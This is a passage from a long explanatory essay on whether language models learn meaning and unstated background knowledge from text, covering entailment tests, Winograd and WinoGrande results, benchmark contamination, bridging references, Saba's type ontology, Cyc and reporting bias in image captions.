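The scores separated the two kinds of pair better than chance, though far from perfectly. But on all four large collections they did so in the wrong direction. Entailing pairs tended to score higher than the others, which means the models assigned a higher probability to a sentence when it followed logically from the one before. The reversed pattern was stronger in models that were better at predicting web text. It remained when the researchers left out contradictions, which one would expect to score low.

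A few kinds of sentence matched the theory's predictions more closely. After "I saw James", for instance, the models tended to assign a lower probability to "I saw James or Olivia" than to "I saw James and Olivia", although only the first follows from "I saw James". Pairs about numbers, such as "at least two" and "at least one", also mostly fitted the original test.

So the models' predictions depend on whether one sentence follows from another, as the theory requires, but the Gricean speaker does not describe the people who wrote the text well. Alternatively, the models may misjudge the probabilities. For example, models of this type tend to copy earlier text, which could make p(yy) too high. To check this, the researchers used a simple statistical method to choose the best weight for each of the four terms. It gave less weight to the terms involving y alone, as expected if the models misjudged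 them, but it still reversed the signs of the terms involving x.

### How often people state what already follows

Merrill and colleagues then looked for redundancy in the text itself. They took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources, and checked whether the sixth followed from the first five. They counted a case only if two automatic classifiers agreed that the sixth sentence followed, and removed mistakes by hand.

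| Source | Sentences that followed from the previous five |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
| Books | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News (news articles) | 1.88% |

A Gricean speaker would hardly ever write such sentences. In place of each one, the speaker could usually write something just as long that told the reader something new. From Shannon's lower estimate of the information in English, the researchers reckoned that a typical alternative would carry at least 10 units of information, which makes the redundant sentence e¹⁰ times less likely. They put the expected rate at about one in 100,000. (The exact figure is nearer one in 22,000, but even that is about fifty times lower than the rate for Wikipedia.)

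About 44 percent of the redundant sentences were repetitions. One reviewer complained that there was a lemon in his beer, then added that it was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36 percent were summaries or conclusions. A reviewer described a restaurant's oysters as watery and too salty, then concluded that they were disappointing.

These figures show that people tend to leave out what their readers already know, but don't always do so. They don't refute the premise, since at least 98 percent of the sentences apparently did add something. But Saba needs the premise to be close to a rule. If ordinary language were "optimally" compressed, as he claims, no sentence could be removed without losing information. In these sources, between one sentence in 400 and one in 50 could be removed without any loss.

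The redundancy also helps a learner. Someone who reads enough restaurant reviews can learn that watery oysters are bad, because reviewers list the faults and then state a verdict that any reader could have guessed. If the reversed scores reflect how people write, models learn about entailment at least partly from people stating what follows, and not just from their leaving it out.

However, the study counted sentences that followed from what the writer had just said. It did not measure how often writers state things everybody already knows, such as that large objects don't fit into small containers. A reviewer may repeat for emphasis that the oysters were bad and still never mention that oysters are food.

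Merrill and colleagues considered two explanations for the reversed scores. One is that speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If so, repeating the first sentence several times before the second should have restored the original direction of the test, but it didn't. The other is that once a writer has given the reasons for a conclusion, readers can take it in easily, so it takes less effort to state. For example, "Olivia lives in Paris" prepares a reader for "Olivia lives in France".

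This second explanation predicts that an irrelevant sentence in between, such as "James lives in Tokyo", should weaken the effect. Such a sentence weakened it in all the models with around 70 billion parameters, but less consistently in smaller ones. The explanation might also account for "I saw James or Olivia", since nothing in "I saw James" leads a reader to expect Olivia. The researchers consider all this preliminary.

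### The secret number

Text also contains direct statements that two things are the same, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", and tests in computer code that require two expressions to have equal values. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much a learner could learn from such statements and tests. Their hypothetical learner can ask any finite number of questions about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must then represent each expression in a way that settles every later comparison, in any context, without asking again.

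This is possible if the language is "strongly transparent", meaning that every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is always 8. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, asks whether each has the same value, and stops at the first that does, which is "8". It reaches the same string from "5+3", which shows that the two expressions are equal.

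English isn't strongly transparent, since "it" can refer to a trophy in one sentence and a suitcase in the next. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues proved that without strong transparency the learner can fail. In their example, each program checks whether a number *n* is smaller than a secret number, which is the same in every program and may be infinite. The learner has to determine when the check is true. If it tests 5, 100 and 1,000 and the check is true each time, the secret number could still be 1,001 or infinite, and these give different results for 2,000. Testing more numbers leaves the same uncertainty about larger ones.

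The proof is only a limited objection to learning from text, because a learner that could run the programs and watch the results would also be stuck. Any finite number of runs leaves several secret numbers possible. The difficulty is in generalizing from a limited number of cases, which people face too. It disappears if the numbers have a limit. If *n* never exceeded a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would be enough. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold there.

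### When meaning depends on context

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether real models have more trouble with languages that aren't transparent. They invented a language of logical formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". They trained two small models on hundreds of millions of statements that one formula equals another. One model predicted the next symbol, as GPT-2 does, and the other filled in blanks, as RoBERTa does. The training data included no statements that a formula equals plain "true" or "false".

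The researchers then changed the language so that "not true" in one part of a formula could reverse what "true" meant in a neighboring part, much as an earlier noun can change what "it" means. They tested whether a simple classifier could detect from a model's internal representations that two new formulas were equal, and whether the model itself could compute the value of a single formula. Guessing would score 50 percent.

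| | Meaning is fixed | Meaning depends on context |
|---|---|---|
| Next-symbol model, comparing two formulas | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| Next-symbol model, evaluating one formula | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Fill-in model, comparing two formulas | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Fill-in model, evaluating one formula | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Bender and Koller had argued that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". The figures in the first column are evidence against this claim, since a model that saw only formulas learned to evaluate new ones. Context made the task harder, but the next-symbol model still did much better than guessing.

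One detail favors Saba. The next-symbol model reached 98.8 percent only when its training data included statements that a formula equals itself and the same equations written in both directions. Without either, it scored 50.5 percent, and reversed equations alone didn't help. A Gricean speaker would never say "a equals a", because it is obvious. In this small language, leaving out the obvious prevented the model from learning. But models trained on ordinary text have other sources of evidence, including the redundancy in reviews and news reports.

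Wu and colleagues also tested English sentences in which one phrase is replaced by another that refers to the same thing. Sometimes this preserves the meaning, since anyone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos. But a woman who wants to meet Yuri Gagarin may not want to meet the first person in space, because she may not know that they are the same man. When the researchers combined both kinds of clause in one sentence, classifiers using the representations in GPT-2 and BERT did little better than guessing at whether a substitution preserved the meaning (50.4 and 51.0 percent accuracy). These were the largest versions of the two models, but the larger had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

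Sometimes the context that settles the meaning isn't in the text at all. A Mandarin speaker can leave out a pronoun entirely and say the equivalent of "ate already", relying on the situation to show who ate. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove an upper limit on how often any system could recover the intended meaning from the utterance alone. If M is the meaning, U the utterance and C the context outside language, the uncertainty that the limit depends on has two parts:

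H[M|U] = H[M|U,C] + I[M;C|U]

Knowing the context would clear up the second part but not the first, and no amount of training text can replace that context. Cheng and Cotterell found support for the theory in experiments with artificial languages, Mandarin sentences with missing pronouns, and descriptions of colors.

This limit applies even to a listener who knows everything about how people use the language, including all the general knowledge they rely on, so it doesn't depend on whether a corpus contains that knowledge. A system might have learned that guitarists play guitars and still be unable to tell from "ate already" who has had dinner.

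## Do systems trained on text now resolve such references?

For many years, word statistics hardly helped programs work out what pronouns refer to. In "The Titanic hit an iceberg. It sank quickly," readers take "it" to mean the ship because ships sink and icebergs don't. In 1978, the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs proposed that programs use such knowledge by checking which kinds of subject and object fit a verb, which linguists call the verb's selectional preferences. Programs should be able to learn these preferences from a corpus, since people write about sinking ships far more often than about sinking icebergs.

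In 2004, Andrew Kehler and colleagues tried to interpret pronouns using 2.8 million pairs of verbs and nouns from a corpus. They attributed the small improvements they saw on a small dataset to chance and concluded that the pairs didn't help. Heinzerling, Moosavi and Strube (2017), in *Revisiting Selectional Preferences for Coreference Resolution*, tried again with about 1.4 billion pairs, 500 times as many. They also used lists of numbers instead of counts, so their program could score pairs missing from its data. It scored "Titanic" at 0.11 as the subject of "sank" and "iceberg" at −0.005.

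Heinzerling and colleagues added these scores to a leading system for coreference resolution, the task of finding the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. The system's result on a standard test rose from 65.60 to 65.90 out of 100. For pronouns, it missed 53 fewer links but made 61 more wrong ones. They thought it debatable whether such a small gain was worth the extra resources.

The program had learned from text that ships sink but seldom needed that fact, so these results support Saba less than they appear to. Hobbs had also shown that simple rules, such as preferring a candidate close to the pronoun in the sentence's structure, resolve many pronouns in ordinary text. Grammar can even override background knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues give an example of Kehler's in which the demonstrators "were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence". Readers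 generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators, although the council's fear would better explain the refusal.

### From 58 to 90 percent

The Winograd Schema Challenge focused on pronouns that such rules can't resolve. Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day and producing about three an hour. This was harder than he and his colleagues had expected, because both versions of a schema have to sound natural, and many promising sentences had no usable second version.

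Schemas were slow to write, so the organizers of the only public competition, held in 2016, started with a qualifying round of 60 pronoun questions taken from existing texts. In one question of this type, from a children's book, Mama sits down beside Sarah, and "gently she stroked her hair and let the child weep". Readers know that "she" is Mama and "her" refers to Sarah.

Six systems took part, and the best answered about 35 of the 60 questions correctly, or 58 percent. If every question had two possible answers, someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. Most of the other systems used hand-written knowledge, the approach that Levesque and colleagues had expected to succeed. These systems had been given only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new questions.

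Two years later, systems built on the language model BERT still did no better than always giving the most common answer on a version of the schemas in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. Scores then rose quickly. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5 percent on the set of 273 questions. In June, another group reached 89.0 percent on the GLUE version, and in November a third reached 90.1 percent on the 273 questions. People score about 95 percent.

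Kocijan was a graduate student at the time. In 2011, the computer scientist Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. The same year, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would inspire clever techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and another of the challenge's creators, now think both were right.

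The 2019 systems had extra training on pronoun questions, so it is unclear how much they had learned from ordinary text. A later experiment is a better comparison with Trinh and Le, whose models had no such training and scored 63.7 percent. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) used Trinh and Le's partial score, which compares how probable the rest of the sentence is after each candidate. On a sample of 100 of the original questions, the 30-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model got 92 percent right. Saba had argued that comparing probabilities in this way could not work, whatever model supplied them.

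### Shortcuts and leaked questions

A high score could still come from something other than background knowledge, such as simple word association. In one schema, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or, in the other version, removed. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so a program can answer without working out what happened. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such questions among the 273, or 13.6 percent.

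The 37 associative questions matter more for the early results than for the later ones. Trinh and Le's models answered about 174 questions correctly. If that included all 37 associative ones, they got only 58 percent of the others right. The system that scored 90.1 percent answered about 246 correctly, so even if it got all 37 right, it still got nearly 89 percent of the others.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues, in *Back to Square One*, also objected to scoring the two versions of a schema separately, which gives half the marks to a system that ignores the changed word. Their stricter score counts a pair only if the system gets both versions right. This has a limited effect on the scores of highly accurate systems. By the formula for pairs given earlier, a system with 90.1 percent accuracy gets both versions right in at least 80 percent of schemas. Elazar and colleagues also changed the form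 of the task and the training. Kocijan and colleagues report that the performance of existing models dropped significantly with all these changes together. Stricter scoring can't account for all of that drop, at least for the best systems. Much of it probably reflects the loss of what the extra training had contributed.

A third possibility is that the models had already seen the questions. The schemas have been on the web for years, and hundreds of articles cite the example of the trophy and the suitcase. RedPajama, a public corpus for training language models, contains 58.2 percent of the original questions, and another corpus, The Pile, contains about 30 percent. RedPajama closely imitates Llama's training data, so Llama's 92 percent is hard to interpret. A schema sentence alone doesn't state what its pronoun refers to, but an article that discusses the sentence often does.

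### WinoGrande and the effect of rewording

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues designed WinoGrande in 2019 to avoid these problems. They paid crowdworkers to write about 44,000 questions, used an algorithm to reduce clues that a machine could exploit, and kept the answers to the test questions private. Each question has a blank to fill instead of a pronoun. People got 94 percent right, and the best model at the time got 79.1 percent.

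Increasing the number of questions lowered their quality. Kocijan and colleagues consider many of them flawed, and Gevers and colleagues discarded 82 of the 1,267 questions in the validation set, the part with public answers, because of problems such as bad grammar or obvious associations.

On WinoGrande, the largest Llama 2 scored 80.2 percent, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters scored 83.7 percent, and GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent, according to their developers. In 2022, researchers estimated from the results of DeepMind's Gopher that a model of that design would need at least 2 quadrillion parameters to match people on the test, nearly 5,000 times as many as the largest Llama 3.1 has. GPT-4 came within seven points of the human score a year later, so extrapolating from one family of models was a poor way to predict progress.

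Gevers and colleagues tested whether such scores survive a change of wording. They paraphrased each sentence so that the blank came at the end. Five language models suggested paraphrases, and the researchers chose the best and corrected it where necessary. They did the same with the sample of 100 original Winograd questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

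| Model | WinoGrande | WinoGrande, paraphrased | Winograd schemas | Winograd schemas, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 69 | 58 | 86 | 54 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78 | 70 | 88 | 66 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74 | 68 | 86 | 58 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 69 | 58 | 82 | 58 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 63 | 52 | 79 | 49 |

All the models did worse on the paraphrased WinoGrande questions, but memorization doesn't seem to be the reason. Pythia's largest version lost 11 points, even though its training data, The Pile, contains none of the validation questions. RedPajama contains 22 of the validation questions, all from academic papers, and the first Llama models did not do significantly better on those than on the rest. Paraphrasing lowered scores much more on questions from the original Winograd set, as one would expect if the models had memorized some of them.

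Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande scores overestimate how well models reason, but they changed the scoring along with the wording. The partial score depends on the words after the blank, and the reworded sentences end with the blank. They therefore compared the probability of the candidates themselves, which Trinh and Le had left out because it favors common words over rare ones. Gevers and colleagues think their new score is the better measure of whether a model has resolved the reference, but they accept that the change in scoring could explain the drop.

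Their results also show how much the testing method can affect a score. In their test, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters scored only 66 percent before any paraphrasing, worse than the smaller Gemma 2. Google reported 83.7 percent for the larger model.

The same study can be used to test an earlier prediction. If text lacks what everybody knows, models should do worst on questions about how physical objects behave, which no adult needs to be told. Gevers and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the questions by the kind of knowledge they require. The largest Llama 2 got 77 percent of the physical questions and 79 percent of the social ones right, but after paraphrasing it got 73 percent and 68 percent. The OPT models also tended to do better on physical questions. This evidence is weak, because the sorting was imperfect and the questions may differ in other ways, but it is the opposite of what the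 missing text argument predicts.

These models are out of date. OPT appeared in 2022, Llama 2 in 2023 and Gemma 2 in 2024, so their difficulties with paraphrases are a poor guide to current systems. WinoGrande has also become less important as a public contest. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, included it in the first version of its leaderboard for open models, which is now archived. Researchers still use it for more routine purposes. *GneissWeb* (2025), for instance, lists it among the tests for comparing sets of training data.

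### Pronouns in ordinary text

*Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada, 2024) found that language models that did well on Winograd schemas did relatively poorly on some supposedly easier pronouns in OntoNotes, a large collection of ordinary texts in which people have marked the expressions that refer to the same thing. The creators of the schemas had assumed that a system able to answer them could also deal with easier pronouns.

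The models included versions of Llama 3.1 with up to 70 billion parameters. Porada compared them with Maverick, a system trained specifically on texts marked for coreference. Combining a language model with such a system gave better results across the collections overall, which suggests the two make different mistakes.

A wrong answer on OntoNotes isn't necessarily a misunderstanding, so these results don't establish that language models learned to solve Winograd schemas without learning what pronouns refer to. In his thesis, Porada shows that collections of this kind define coreference differently, for instance when an expression stands for a kind of thing rather than a particular one. Someone who understands the text but hasn't learned a collection's rules will lose marks, whereas Maverick has learned such rules from examples. Porada also cites a 2024 study in which researchers read language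 models' answers themselves. In many cases the models seemed to have resolved the references, although they scored badly on the standard tests.

Either way, the result weakens the case for treating Winograd scores as a measure of reference resolution in general. It gives less support to Saba's view that pronouns are difficult when readers have to rely on unstated knowledge, because the models did better on questions designed to require such knowledge.

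Another of Porada's experiments gives more support to Saba's claim that a system needs a hierarchy of types. Porada tested whether models judge the plausibility of an event consistently when a more general word replaces a specific one. For example, a model that rates it plausible for a kid to like marmalade should also rate it plausible for a person to like food. The language models he tested were often inconsistent, but they were based on RoBERTa, which dates from 2019.

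### Things the text never names

Winograd schemas always mention what the pronoun refers to, so they can't test Saba's most serious objection, which concerned things that the text never names. Work on bridging comes closer to testing it. In "I went to a wedding last week. The reception was really fun," the text names the wedding and the reception but doesn't state the connection between them.

Levine and Zeldes (2025), in *GUMBridge*, marked such connections in 24 kinds of English text, from fiction and legal documents to podcasts and recorded conversations. They found 5,698 in 291,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), or about one in every 51. This is one of the few direct measurements of how often readers have to supply something that a text leaves out. The count excludes metonymy and connections that readers can do without, but about a fifth of the connections it includes involve comparisons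 such as "other women", where the wording makes it fairly clear that something came before.

About half belong to a broad class that Levine and Zeldes call associative. It includes the reception at a wedding, the parent of a child, and the victim of a murder. Linguists call the victim an implicit argument, because a murder must have a victim even when the sentence doesn't mention one.

They then tested GPT-5 on three tasks. In the first, a system has to find the phrases that depend on something earlier in the text. Researchers score this with a measure called F1, which combines precision P (the share of the system's choices that are correct) with recall R (the share of the correct phrases that it finds):

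F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the second task, the system receives a phrase such as "the reception" and has to say what it depends on. In the third, it receives both the phrase and what it depends on, and has to name the relation between them. In *LLMBridge*, Levine and Zeldes (2026) repeated the tests with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding some grammatical checks and extra questions about phrases that looked promising.

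| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the phrases (F1, as a percentage) | 40 | 50 | 62 |
| Saying what a phrase depends on | 49% | 57% | 84% |
| Naming the relation | 69% | 77% | 79% |

Newer models have since replaced both of these, but the results are much more recent than those for paraphrased schemas. They show a clear gap between models and people in the first two tasks. When Gemini had to find the phrases in raw text and identify what each one depended on, its F1 was only 31 percent. On two older collections of newspaper articles, its F1 was 29 and 20 percent, although these were the best results reported.

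The human figures make the gap look somewhat wider than it is. The 84 percent figure covers only phrases that two people had both found, presumably the clearer ones, while the models also had to handle the rest. Gemini saw only the 150 tokens before each sentence, and in a small share of cases the answer was further back. Agreement between people also varies a great deal. The two authors had an F1 of 79 percent with each other, but one pair of trained graduate students had only 24 percent.

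Some of Gemini's apparent mistakes may also be connections people overlooked. On one of the newspaper collections, it found 74 percent of the phrases people had marked, but only 23 percent of its choices matched theirs. That collection has less than half as many connections per thousand words as the newer one, and Levine and Zeldes suspect that the people who marked the older collections missed some.

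Saba's argument is about background knowledge, so the third task may be the most informative. Given "a murder" and "the victim", a system can name the relation only if it has learned how the two are usually related. Gemini did this about as well as people. It seems to have had most of the knowledge it needed, but to have been worse at identifying which phrases required it.

An experiment with a much smaller model suggests the same. Levine and Zeldes trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 4,000 marked connections, and its accuracy at identifying what a phrase depends on rose from 12 to 30 percent. As with the solved examples in the color test, the model probably learned more about what the task required than about events such as weddings and murders.

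Some connections are still harder than others. Gemini was more likely to link "the soil" to a garden bed mentioned earlier than to detect an associative connection, such as that between a murder and its victim. It also missed more connections when the related phrases were far apart. GPT-5 did worse on spoken language than on writing. This fits Saba's view that everyday speech leaves the most for the listener to supply, but speech differs from writing in other ways.

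### Saba's position since 2023

Saba wrote in The Gradient in 2021 that statistics can't even approximate semantics. But in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023), he accepted that language models had captured "syntax and quite a bit of semantics". He went further in another paper that year, writing that the models' abilities had made Searle's best-known argument against machine understanding somewhat irrelevant. In that argument, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. Saba replies that mastering a language's syntax brings much of its semantics with it.

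He still holds that language models will always fail in some contexts, however large they become. His evidence is a series of exchanges with chat models. The last example below, about two people who met on vacation in Paris, comes from *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models* (Saba, 2023).

| Sentence | Model's interpretation | Saba's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the book on the table in the briefcase." | The table is in the briefcase | The book should go into the briefcase |
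| "A journalist from the BBC is always present in every civil war." | There is one journalist | Each war has its own journalist |
| "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment." | There is one state | There are several states |
| "Mary gave a very informed talk." | The talk was informed | Mary was informed |
| "The waiter told Rita that the loud omelet wants another beer." | The sentence is confused | The person eating the omelet wants a beer |
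| Sara hopes to "relive those beautiful two weeks." | The text doesn't give the length of the stay in Paris | They spent two weeks there |

The table in the briefcase and the single journalist who attends every civil war are plain mistakes. Other answers are open to dispute. A speaker could mean the senators of one particular state. The question about Mary's talk was what "informed" modifies, and grammatically it does modify "talk".

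Saba blames these failures on missing background knowledge. He writes that the model misplaced the table because it has no knowledge of how books, tables and briefcases relate to each other in the world. The answer about the omelet doesn't fit this explanation very well. The model produced the objection that omelets typically "don't have desires or drink beer", which hardly anyone can have written down, but it didn't go on to infer that the waiter must mean the customer.

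Other failures on his list have little to do with missing text. Saba asked whether "Madrid" could replace "the capital of Spain" in the sentence "John thinks Madrid was not always the capital of Spain". The model answered yes and produced "John thinks Madrid was not always Madrid". Saba thinks neural networks can represent what an expression refers to but not how it refers to it, so they treat the two expressions as interchangeable. If he is right, the fault is in the networks' design, and training them on text that spelled out everything speakers leave unsaid would not correct it.

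Some of the failures lasted at least until 2024. That year, Saba tested several models on the sentence "I threw away the newspaper I was reading because they fired my favorite columnist". The newspaper is a physical object when someone throws it away and an organization when it fires people. None of the models separated the two, although GPT-4 and Llama 3 did best on his tests overall. When he asked for a diagram of the things mentioned and how they were related, the models' diagrams showed the physical newspaper firing the columnist.

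In his other tests from 2024, Saba included new sentences with pronouns. In one, Mary asks Sara when the library closes because "she" always goes there. Saba concedes that "she" could be either of them, but thinks it should be Sara, since a regular visitor would know the opening hours. The model chose Mary. In another test, a model took a friendly taxi to be a friendly vehicle rather than one with a friendly driver. Saba admits that some readers may not see why such subtle errors matter, but argues that a company turning text into a database needs exact results, and that a system that records the vehicle as friendly will later give wrong answers about it.

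These exchanges show that the models of 2023 and 2024 could make such mistakes, but not how often they did. Saba judged the answers himself and did not compare them with those of a group of readers. The models are also several generations old. The 2026 results on bridging, and on requests that are bound to fail for an obvious reason, suggest that newer models still overlook unstated connections, but they don't show whether a current model would put the table in the briefcase.

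Saba proposes replacing the models' numbers with explicit lists of what people can sensibly say about each thing. He builds the lists by querying a language model. In one example, he leaves a gap in the sentence "Everyone I know enjoyed [MASK] 'The Prince'" and collects the words that could fill it. The model ranks "reading" highest, followed by "writing" and "editing". A system trained on text thus supplies the word missing from "John enjoyed the book", Saba's simplest example of missing text.

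## Can the missing knowledge be supplied from outside ordinary text?

Bar-Hillel dismissed the idea of giving a machine a universal encyclopedia, but in 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began to write something like one. He named the project Cyc, after "encyclopedia", though he wanted it to contain what encyclopedia writers leave out because they assume their readers know it. An encyclopedia gives the date of Napoleon's death, for example, without adding that he fought no battles afterward.

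### Asking people to write it down

Lenat's staff entered such knowledge in a logical language, and a program drew conclusions from it. This answered one of Bar-Hillel's objections, because nobody had to enter separately that a room with eight chairs has more than five. Lenat planned for about ten years of work, after which he hoped Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. When he died in 2023, the project was almost forty years old and Cyc held tens of millions of statements. Companies had used it for particular tasks, but it had not become the general reader he had hoped for.

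Saba says that decades of work on representing knowledge, including Cyc, "faltered". He attributes this to researchers starting from their own theories of how the world is structured, without any agreed principles. Cyc's inference that everyone born before 1900 was famous suggests a more ordinary difficulty, that people choose what to enter.

Later projects collected background knowledge from the public. For ATOMIC, which Maarten Sap and colleagues released in 2019, crowdworkers described the likely causes and effects of about 24,000 everyday events. Given an event in which one person compliments another, for example, they wrote what the first person probably wanted and how the second would react. This produced about 877,000 short if-then statements in plain English. The task required people to state obvious things that most conversations leave out.

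Kamath and colleagues probably give collections like ATOMIC too much credit when they write that these overcame reporting bias in text. The largest models in the color tests named most colors correctly without such a collection, and in 2026 the strongest chat models still went along with many plans that were bound to fail for an obvious reason. A collection also covers only the events its makers thought of. Researchers tried to get around this by training a language model, COMET, on ATOMIC to write statements about new events. Judges accepted roughly three quarters of its statements.

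### The omelet and the missing diner

Saba would supply the knowledge as a hierarchy of types, or ontology. He separates what a thing is from what people say about it. In standard logic, "Julie is an articulate person" makes two claims, that Julie is a person and that she is articulate. In Saba's analysis, "person" is a type that "articulate" already presupposes, so the sentence means the same as "Julie is articulate". A car is a vehicle and a vehicle is a physical object, so whatever people can say of physical objects they can also say of a car.

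Sometimes a sentence assigns two types to the same thing. Saba's rule for combining them is roughly this:

1. If one type falls under the other, keep the narrower one.
2. Otherwise, find the most salient relation between the two types, keep both, and add the relation to the meaning.
3. If there is no such relation, reject the reading.

The last step removes wrong meanings. In "Jon cancelled the party", the object of "cancelled" has to be an event, so the party can't be a political one. "Jon promoted the party" remains ambiguous, as it should.

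Applied to "The omelet wants a beer", the rule works as follows. "Want" expects a person as its subject and any kind of thing as its object. A beer is a thing, so the object causes no trouble. But an omelet isn't a kind of person, and a person isn't a kind of omelet, so the subject's types clash. The rule then looks for a relation between people and food, finds eating, and adds a person x:

EATING(x, the omelet) and WANTING(x, a beer)

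Saba puts this phrase, "person eating", in brackets. The clash shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it, since people also cook omelets, order them and carry them to tables. The rule picks eating because someone has already recorded that eating is the most salient relation between people and food, so that record contains most of the background knowledge.

The rule also works only when there is a clash. If the waiter says "the omelet is sitting by the window", he may well mean the customer, but food can sit by a window too, so there is no clash to trigger a search for a person. Similarly, the types alone don't show what "it" refers to in the trophy sentence, because trophies and suitcases can both be big.

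One relation for each pair of types may not be enough, either. Saba points out that "Barcelona" means the city's residents when it votes for independence, its team when it loses to Real Madrid, and its government when it announces a curfew. All three are groups of people, so he concludes that the types must be much finer. That would bring the ontology closer to the size of Cyc.

He wants to discover these types in the way people talk instead of inventing them, as he thinks Lenat and others did. His test comes from the philosopher Fred Sommers. "Delicious apple" makes sense and "delicious Thursday" doesn't, whether or not any particular apple is delicious. For each property p, one collects the set of things that p can sensibly describe:

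C_p = { c : it makes sense to say p of c }

If one set lies inside another, the members of the inner set form a narrower type. Whatever can be hungry can also be heavy, but some heavy things can't be hungry, so living things are a kind of physical thing. People assemble cars, computers and couches, which suggests that all three are artifacts. Of these, only cars and computers can be running or switched off, which suggests a narrower type, machines.

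Saba's ontology depends on judgments about what makes sense. In 2023, he proposed getting these by analyzing a large corpus, and he took sample lists of words from GPT-4. The ontology would therefore come from text, and if text lacked the necessary knowledge, the ontology would too. The corpus would also contain figures of speech, such as heavy hearts, hungry markets and perhaps an omelet that wants a beer. A program that couldn't already recognize these as figurative would list omelets among the things that can want. Saba also suggests weighting properties by how often people mention them, which would build reporting bias into the ontology.

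GPT-4's lists raise another doubt about salience, because the most salient relation between a person and a book seems to depend on the sentence and not just on the types. When Saba asked GPT-4 to fill the gap in "Jon has [MASK] the book", its list began with "wrote", and "read" came fifth. For the sentence about enjoying "The Prince", "reading" came first.

Saba worked through his examples by hand in these papers. He built small fragments of the hierarchy but reported no program that applies the rule to new sentences and no comparison with how readers interpret them.

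### What captions leave out

A photograph of bananas shows that they are yellow, whether or not the caption mentions it. According to Kamath and colleagues, models trained on pictures and captions handle color well, partly because black looks much the same on shoes as on a horse. They expected these models to have more trouble with position, number, negation and time. Someone captioning a picture of two pets will probably write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", and will hardly ever add that there are no parrots.

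To check this, they searched large collections of captions for words such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before", and read samples to see how often the words described the picture. In "Jeans under $25", for example, "under" doesn't express a spatial relation. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, an estimated 0.1 percent express one of the spatial relations they looked for. The estimates were 0.1 percent for negation, 0.2 percent for time and 1.7 percent for counts. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent of captions.

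They then had models choose the right description of a picture, or state the number of objects in it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

| | Position | Negation | Counting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 11 | 50 |
| CLIP (version H/14) | 26 | 13 | 60 | 59 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 62 | 28 | 49 | 75 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 88 | 41 | 84 | 81 |
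| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 98 | 56 | 86 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 22 | 91 | 95 |
| OpenAI o1 | 98 | 65 | 88 | 97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 | 49 | 88 | 85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 42 | 92 | 84 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The ten models trained on public data averaged 54 points below people. Six were versions of CLIP, which only scores how well a caption matches a picture. The other four, which generate text, were about 40 points below. CLIP scored below chance on negation because it ignored the word "not". When asked to choose a true caption of the form "a photo of a car that is not red", it tended to pick one that named a color the car did have.

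Scale didn't solve the problem for CLIP. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions that differed in size and amount of training. More computing power brought no improvement on position or time and very little on negation. It helped with counting, but matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Translating captions from other languages into English and adding them to the training data didn't help overall either, which suggests that speakers of many languages leave out the same things.

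Rarity may be only part of the reason, since a tenth of a percent of LAION is still about two million captions. CLIP is trained to pick out a picture's caption from a batch. If only one caption in the batch mentions a cat and a dog, CLIP can find it without using "left of", as Kamath and colleagues point out. A model that has to predict every word of a caption can't ignore "left" so easily, which may help explain why the text-generating models did better.

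The results for closed models also suggest that these gaps are not permanent. Several were nearly perfect on position, and o1's score on time was within three points of the human score. The developers don't publish their training data, so these results may come from scale, more explicit captions, or both. All the closed models in the study date from 2024, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the low scores on negation are weak evidence about current systems.

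Kamath and colleagues also tested a remedy. They asked crowdworkers to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, three of them from existing projects. The table gives the number of captions out of 100 that expressed each kind of information:

| Instructions | Position | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (nothing specific) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
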